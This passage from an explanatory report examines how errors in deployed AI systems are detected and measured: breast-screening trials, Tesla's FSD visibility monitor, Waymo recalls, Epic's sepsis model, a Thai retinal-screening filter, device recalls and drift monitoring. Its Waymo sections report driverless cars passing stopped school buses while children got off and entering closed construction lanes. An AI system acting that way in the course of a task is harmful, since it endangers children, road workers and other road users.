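Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together so that the rule approaches the best possible one given enough data. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied a related method to existing medical software in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. On past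 mammograms from a UK screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The study used clinicians' stored decisions, so the result does not include any change in how they behave once they know that the software has sent them the difficult cases.

### Screening trials in which the team did better

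Large trials in breast screening do include such changes, and their results are much better than one would expect from the experiments with false suggestions. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

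Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, and did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the ordinary group.

Finding more cancers does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This shows that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin set in advance, but the difference could be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI.

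The PRAIM study in Germany, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), covered 463,094 women in routine screening. When radiologists used AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when they did not, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments did not remove.

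These trials measure the result of the whole team, as Waymo's crash record does for its fleet. They do not show that radiologists catch most of the software's errors. A team can improve even if the radiologists seldom correct the software, provided the software finds enough cancers they would have missed. The evidence also applies only where trained readers examine every mammogram and a second reader examines the riskiest ones. A hospital that lets the software dismiss low-risk mammograms without a reader could not rely on this evidence.

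PRAIM also reversed the usual roles by having software check radiologists. After a radiologist judged a mammogram normal, the software prompted a second look if it rated the image highly suspicious. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A wrong warning adds a few minutes of rereading and may lead to an unnecessary recall.

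## Detection failures in vehicles on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 feature because it steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras, which work poorly in glare, fog and dust, so Tesla added a runtime monitor, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor works. Waymo has had to recall its driverless cars several times for a different reason. They drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, apparently without signalling any uncertainty.

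### Tesla's visibility monitor

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the visibility monitor as part of this change and installed it by software update. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved monitor the next day.

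In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 2.4 million vehicles after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In terms of the argument from detection, the monitor missed some hazardous errors and flagged others too late.

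The monitor uses the same cameras as FSD's perception, but it can still detect poor visibility because a washed-out image is evidence of it. The shared cameras alone therefore do not explain the failures. Input monitors are usually best at detecting lighting and weather conditions, but judging how much glare or fog is too much is harder. An image may show the lane markings clearly while hiding a stopped car 150 metres ahead, and the monitor has to raise the alarm before that car becomes visible.

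Tesla holds that the driver is in charge. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver can see fog but cannot tell how much it impairs the cameras. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

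Tesla also concluded that its improved monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. But these crashes are probably harder cases than average, because the old monitor had failed to prevent any of them, so the new monitor could catch well over a third of visibility errors in general. To measure the new monitor's coverage, Tesla would also have to count the times when a warning came early enough and nobody crashed.

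Tesla may not have a full count of the crashes. It told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so the count of nine is a minimum. This undermines the premise that developers have evidence from real-world use.

### What NHTSA wants to know

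NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, several of them for inputs to the residual-rate formula. The agency asks how long the monitor takes to recognise glare or fog after it first comes into view, how long the system then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when the driver gets an alert, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off.

These intervals would matter if, for example, a car were travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras could not see because of low sun, and the glare came into view 8 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle.

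| Step | Time taken | Time left at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor recognises the glare | 3 s | 5 s |
| Car alerts the driver | 1 s | 4 s |
| Driver takes control | 2.7 s | 1.3 s |

The driver then has about 43 metres to brake, but needs 79 metres to stop when decelerating at 7 metres per second squared. The car hits the stationary vehicle at about 81 km/h. To prevent the crash, the alert would have to come at least 5.1 seconds before impact, so the monitor would have to recognise the glare within 1.9 seconds. If a test recorded only whether the monitor raised an alarm, the monitor would pass despite the crash.

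NHTSA also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all. This may be the hardest request to answer, because Tesla can list only the conditions it has discovered. Other requests cover the thresholds, the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and how many training images showed fog, glare or dust.

False alarms may have influenced the design too. NHTSA asks Tesla for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and asks whether the monitor then missed more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with frequent warnings, but a driver who has looked away is less likely to notice a silent yellow message.

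In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of camera performance from glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this or which cars had it. The technique would probably help less in fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents.

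The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each matches what FSD can do. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". These statements matter for the safety argument because Tesla relies on the driver to catch what the monitor misses, and a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

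NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. It also asked Tesla whether it plans a recall for each change to the monitor and, if not, why not.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to obstruct school buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This version could classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature for avoiding obstruction had not caused this behaviour before the update.

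A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images or low confidence would probably not have raised an alarm. The cars had evidently recognised the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. The error came later, in judging whether they were blocking it. A fixed rule could have prevented the error by keeping the car stationary until the bus's lights went off and its stop arm folded in. But the rule would still depend on reading the lights correctly, and the remote agent in Austin misread them.

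Through its own field monitoring, Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September 2025, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then carried on before a school bus's stop arm had folded in. In October, its engineers investigated the increase in such events and identified the cause. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

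Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email from NHTSA to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The company believed that its November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

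### Checking whether the fix worked

When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, it had too little driving data to tell much about whether the update had worked. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Between the end of the update and the recall filing, the fleet drove about 6.6 million miles. By the rule of three, even if there were no citations over that distance, Waymo could conclude only that the rate was now below one per 2.2 million miles, a reduction of about 45%. To show a 90% reduction, it would have needed 36 million miles without a citation, or about 18 weeks of driving, and longer if the period included school holidays.

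Waymo also tested the software before releasing it. Such tests can show whether a car still drives on because its software classifies it as blocking the bus. They are much less useful for detecting other causes of the same violation, such as the remote agent's mistake in January 2026, which happened after the fix.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later violations.

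The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the end of that replacement and the query. If NHTSA's count covers this whole period and 60% of the violations came after the fix, weekly violations fell by more than 60%. If 90% came after it, weekly violations more than doubled. The fleet also grew during this time, so the rate per mile would look somewhat better in either case.

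The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally before and after the software fix, which accounts for the growing fleet and school holidays.

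### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
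|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June |
| 25 June | Began driving on freeways again | All cars had the new software by 29 June |
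| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | California restricted freeway driving on 11 November, and Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November |

In the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, Waymo gave two possible causes. The software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or did not recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car may detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. As with the school buses, the software applies a sensible goal in the wrong situation. In the second case, nothing prompts the car to slow down or request help.

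The June remedy improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and allowed remote staff to do more once a car had entered one. Slowing down is a reasonable fallback when detection is uncertain, but it relies on the same recognition that had failed, so it does not help when a car fails to detect the cones at all.

The number of cars overstates the evidence about the defect. Seven cars that enter closed lanes in the same region on the same day are closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven independent failures. Counting each day as one failure gives three failures in April and May. After freeway driving resumed, the next reported events came in October. At the end of September, Waymo could have pointed to about 14 weeks without a known failure, but eight more events followed in just over five weeks.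 The published accounts do not establish whether the fix never covered the conditions the cars met in October or whether a later change to the software or routes brought the problem back.

Two incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to intervene. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV said these incidents came after restrictions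 and corrective actions for the May events.

The restriction will stay in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, and the California halt was the second there in a year. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service.

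On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's cars are staying off freeways until it has a software remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. An officer's directions still apply when the officer is briefly hidden from view. Few details have been published, but the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded what it had already learned about the pedestrian's movement.

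### Outsiders as error detectors

Waymo found the first school bus case itself, but people outside the company detected many of the later errors. School districts in Austin and Atlanta documented violations and reported them to the police, who issued citations (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry because of a media report. A widely shared video showed the car trying to get past the Highway Patrol. A passenger who was in one of the cars in a San Francisco construction zone in May told reporters that it "started freaking out" near the merge (The Washington Times, 2026).

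Regulators could use such reports to estimate how many errors a company's own monitoring misses. As an invented example, suppose cameras on school buses record 20 violations in a city, the company's logs identify 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The logs contain half of the violations the cameras recorded. If they also contain half of all violations, the true total is 30, and five are on neither list. This calculation assumes the two lists are independent. If both tend to miss the same violations, such as those that happen in the dark, the true total is higher.

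Outsiders notice only some kinds of error, usually those that happen where there are cameras or witnesses. A school bus may carry cameras, and a construction zone has workers and often police. Nobody is likely to report a driverless car that misjudges a cyclist on an empty street and happens to miss. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean the cars behaved better there or fewer people were watching.

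Tesla's failures are harder for outsiders to detect because the driver may correct the error. If a driver sees a stopped car through the fog and brakes, the monitor's failure leaves no crash report. NHTSA therefore depends heavily on Tesla's records to find failures that did not end in a crash. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can search every car's data for a particular kind of event once it knows what to look for.

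### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's defence

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, published in June 2026, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, argued that Waymo's quick fixes had failed three times. The cases involved school buses, construction zones and flooded roads, for which Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in the spring. Each time, Koopman wrote, the company kept driving after a fix that it said had handled the problem, and more incidents followed. The recalls came only after prominent news stories, although he accepted that this does not prove the stories caused them.

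Koopman thinks Waymo should have investigated urgently after the first construction zone event on 11 April, before five more followed a week later. Waymo has not said whether it did. Koopman also asks how Waymo validates quick fixes, whether other fixes have failed without publicity, and whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one learned model does most of the driving, has made errors harder to correct. The events of October and November strengthened the criticism because the problem had returned, this time after a formal recall remedy.

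Waymo describes its latest recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it expands, and says its cars reduce crashes caused by human impairment, distraction and error. Its best defence rests on that safety claim. If Waymo stopped its whole service after every rare error, many passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who injure people more often according to the crash record described earlier. Some of the school districts' videos also show human drivers passing school buses alongside Waymo's cars. Waymo can correct thousands of cars within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

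The defence is a convincing reason not to shut down the whole service, but Koopman's criticism is mostly about what the cars should do until a fix is proven. A good average crash rate is a poor measure of the risk to a construction worker behind a row of cones. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in eight entries.

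Stopping all freeway driving was a more reliable interim measure than the one Waymo chose in April. A car's map shows which roads are freeways, so this restriction works even if the software cannot recognise cones. The April measure relied on better information about closures and a better response to them, but seven cars still drove into closed lanes in May. Avoiding freeways does give passengers longer trips on ordinary streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists.

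For school buses, Austin's school district had requested an equally simple restriction, which would have taken Waymo's cars off the road at some of the busiest times of day. Waymo could have made a stronger case for refusing by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars had met since the fix and how many they had passed.

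## Detection failures and drift in clinical use

School districts and police could count many of Waymo's errors because the cars made them in public. Errors in clinical software are seldom visible when they happen. If stroke software gives a patient with a blocked artery a score of 0.41, nobody can tell that the score is wrong until a doctor diagnoses the blockage some other way. By then, treatment may also have changed the patient's outcome.

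### Late, missing and altered outcomes

A missed stroke usually becomes obvious within hours or days, but a cancer missed at screening can take a year or more to appear. Some patients move away or die of something else first, and their records never show the error.

Diagnoses are also more often missing for patients the software didn't flag, because hospitals test them less. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 patients have a disease and the software flags 80 of them. The hospital tests everyone the software flagged but only a tenth of the others, so it finds the 80 and about 2 of the 20 that the software missed. The software then seems to detect 98% of cases, although the true figure is 80%.

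Treatment can make a correct alarm look false. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, a system that estimates how likely a patient is to go into septic shock with standard care alone. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.) If an alarm prompts extra treatment and the patient recovers without going into septic shock, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

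Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would go into shock with standard care. The software flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and extra treatment saves half of the 80:

| | With standard care alone | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent detection rate | 80% | 67% |
| Alarms that look correct | 40% | 20% |

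If the treatment had saved all 80, the software would seem to have missed every case. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off working software because successful treatment had made it look inaccurate.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that AUROC and accuracy are biased after a model's release unless the analysis accounts for each patient's chance of being treated. One correction gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but there are hardly any such patients if clinicians treat nearly everyone the software flags. The paper on TREWS proposes looking only at patients who received standard care and checking their outcomes at each level of predicted risk. However, if clinicians give extra treatment to the sickest patients at each level, the remaining patients are healthier and the predicted risks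 look too high.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

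Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in those stays clinicians had often begun treatment in time. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why the researchers' accuracy figures differed from Epic's. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help a patient whose doctor has not noticed it.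 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the first version of the sepsis model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold for each version at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

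| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

Version 2 performed better at every site, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, on a scale of 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or get many more alerts than it expected.

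The 60% detection rate also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because the model has no reliable score that early for a patient without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the detection rate there falls to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues collected their data while version 2 was sending alerts, and their definition of sepsis required a clinician to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that led to it being scored as correct. A patient whom both the model and the clinicians missed would not count as a sepsis case. Both effects inflate the model's measured performance, though successful treatment can lower it. The proportion of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the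 alerts did not greatly change who received the label.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 still used the original. Hospitals have to fit the new model to local data and choose a threshold, which may explain part of the delay.

### An image filter in Thai clinics

A monitor can also disrupt care even when it works as designed. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, who need screening for an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google Health's software could give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and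 colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses.

The software's input monitor, designed to reject poor images, rejected more than a fifth of all images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

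The benefit of such a filter depends on what happens to the patients whose images it rejects. Suppose it rejects the images of 200 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and all 200 are referred to a specialist. If the software would have missed 30% of the cases on these poor images, reading them anyway would leave 6 patients undiagnosed. If 40% of the referred patients never reach the specialist, the filter leaves 8 undiagnosed and sends many healthy people on an unnecessary trip. A laboratory test of the filter would count the 6 errors it prevented but not the 8 diagnoses missed because patients never saw a specialist.

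Google's team began working with clinic staff to improve the process. Ideas included letting nurses use their own judgment in borderline cases and making the model work better with imperfect images. Poor lighting caused many rejections, so improving it would also help.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls give a broader view than studies of single products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database as of November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

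About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route, which does not require prospective testing on patients. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly linked to recall risk. Better testing before release might therefore have caught some of these errors, although neither study can prove it.

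Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possible reason is that large companies have more customers, so defects in their devices are more likely to be discovered.

Lee and colleagues' recall count includes every pairing of a device with a recall number, so one problem could count several times, and it leaves out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. A "diagnostic or measurement error" can also come from a faulty sensor or display, so the category does not show how often a learned component was wrong. A device without recalls may still make many errors, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a problem that somebody has noticed.

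### Adverse-event reports and surgical navigation

Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 63% of them. The database does not record how often each device is used, and some manufacturers may report more diligently than others, so this share doesn't show that the two products were the worst devices.

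None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both the reporter indicated that the device was not involved. The available categories (malfunction, injury and death) are a poor fit for software that works well on average but often misses a disease in one group of patients.

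The surgical device TruDi illustrates how hard it is to draw conclusions from these reports. It shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning to it in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before the change and has received at least 100 since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people, and most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

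Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the device or its AI had caused any injury.

Integra is right that the reports cannot establish the cause. Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25, but surgeons may also have used TruDi much more often, and publicity may have led more people to report problems. A wrong instrument position could also come from the tracking equipment, which is a separate part of such a system, rather than from the machine learning, which identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plans a path between two points. Still, the steep rise is a good reason to compare what TruDi displayed in each operation with where the instruments really were.

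Reuters also found 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors that use AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed, but declined to explain every case in full. Outsiders cannot check Medtronic's conclusion without the recordings.

### Kinds of drift

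Even an accurate device can become less accurate after release. Drift covers several changes with different remedies, as the stroke software illustrates:

| Change | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | The hospital buys a new scanner | The network may misread the images |
| Frequency of disease (prevalence shift) | The hospital becomes a regional stroke centre | A larger share of flagged scans are real strokes |
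| Link between input and correct answer (concept drift) | A new treatment makes smaller blockages worth finding | A low score that used to be acceptable is now an error |

Confusing a change in a model's inputs with a change in disease prevalence can do harm. If stroke-detection software flags more scans because more patients are having strokes, a hospital that raises the threshold to bring the number of flags back down will miss some of those strokes. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites research in which mistaking a change in inputs for a change in prevalence led to corrections that made predicted probabilities less accurate.

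### Input tests, output tests and control charts

An input test compares recent data with a reference set, usually without diagnoses. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. Suppose half of 400 reference scans are below a certain brightness, but 70% of the latest 400 scans are. The largest gap is therefore at least 0.20. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap above about 0.10 only 5% of the time, so the images have very probably changed.

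An output test checks for changes in the model's scores or in the share of cases it flags. Suppose the stroke software reads 200 scans a week and normally flags 20. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. A standard control chart sets its limits three standard deviations from the average, so it raises an alarm if the software flags fewer than 8 or more than 32 scans in a week.

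If drift raises the average from 20 to 24, this chart would take roughly half a year to notice. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 22)

Here xₜ is the number of scans flagged in week t, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds 21. In normal weeks S keeps falling back towards zero, but when an average of 24 scans are flagged each week, it grows by about 2 a week and triggers an alarm after ten or eleven weeks on average. Zamzmi and colleagues favour CUSUM for radiology because it detects small, gradual changes well and needs little computing power.

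Neither kind of test shows whether the outputs are right. The chart would look the same whether strokes had increased or a fault had made the software flag healthy patients.

### How many diagnoses an audit needs

To measure accuracy, a hospital needs labelled cases, meaning scans for which it knows the right answer. Suppose it wants to notice if the stroke software's sensitivity, the share of strokes it detects, falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital collects n confirmed strokes and raises an alarm if the software missed too many. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants at least an 80% chance of noticing the fall. A standard approximation gives

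n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell curve values for the 5% and the 80%. An exact calculation gives 78 strokes, with an alarm at 13 or more misses. On average, the software would miss about 8 of the 78 at its old sensitivity and 16 at the new one.

The hospital in the earlier example had 10,000 scans and 20 missed strokes a year. At a sensitivity of 90%, that is 200 strokes a year, so collecting 78 takes almost five months. If a fifth of the patients belong to a group in which the software might do worse, auditing that group alone takes about two years. In breast screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 people, collecting 78 cancers requires about 15,600 mammograms and enough follow-up to find the missed ones.

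The hospital also has to find the strokes that the software missed. If it re-reads a random sample of unflagged scans, it will find a missed stroke in about 0.2% of them at the old sensitivity and 0.4% at the new one. Telling these rates apart takes more than 4,000 scans, or over 330 hours of reading at five minutes each. Concentrating on scans that scored just below the threshold would find more errors per hour but overlook strokes in scans that scored far below it.

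Checking more often doesn't solve this problem, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one over a year.

Labels are easiest to get where clinicians read every scan anyway. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software reports normal X-rays on its own, hospitals can no longer compare its reports with a radiologist's. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

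Some developers use a second AI model to judge the clinical system's outputs, but that model can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having this judge re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, which can reveal a change in the judge. Clinicians must also review fresh cases, because the fixed set cannot show how well the judge handles the hospital's current patients.

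### Drift without a loss of accuracy, and the reverse

Hospitals would like to rely on input tests because labels are hard to obtain, but a test can detect a change in the data that barely affects the model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their model checked each image for 14 findings. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed almost constant.

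The stable AUROC does not prove that every patient was safe, because it was an average across 14 findings and could hide a problem with one of them or with a disease not on the list. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, average measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings were more likely to reveal the shift.

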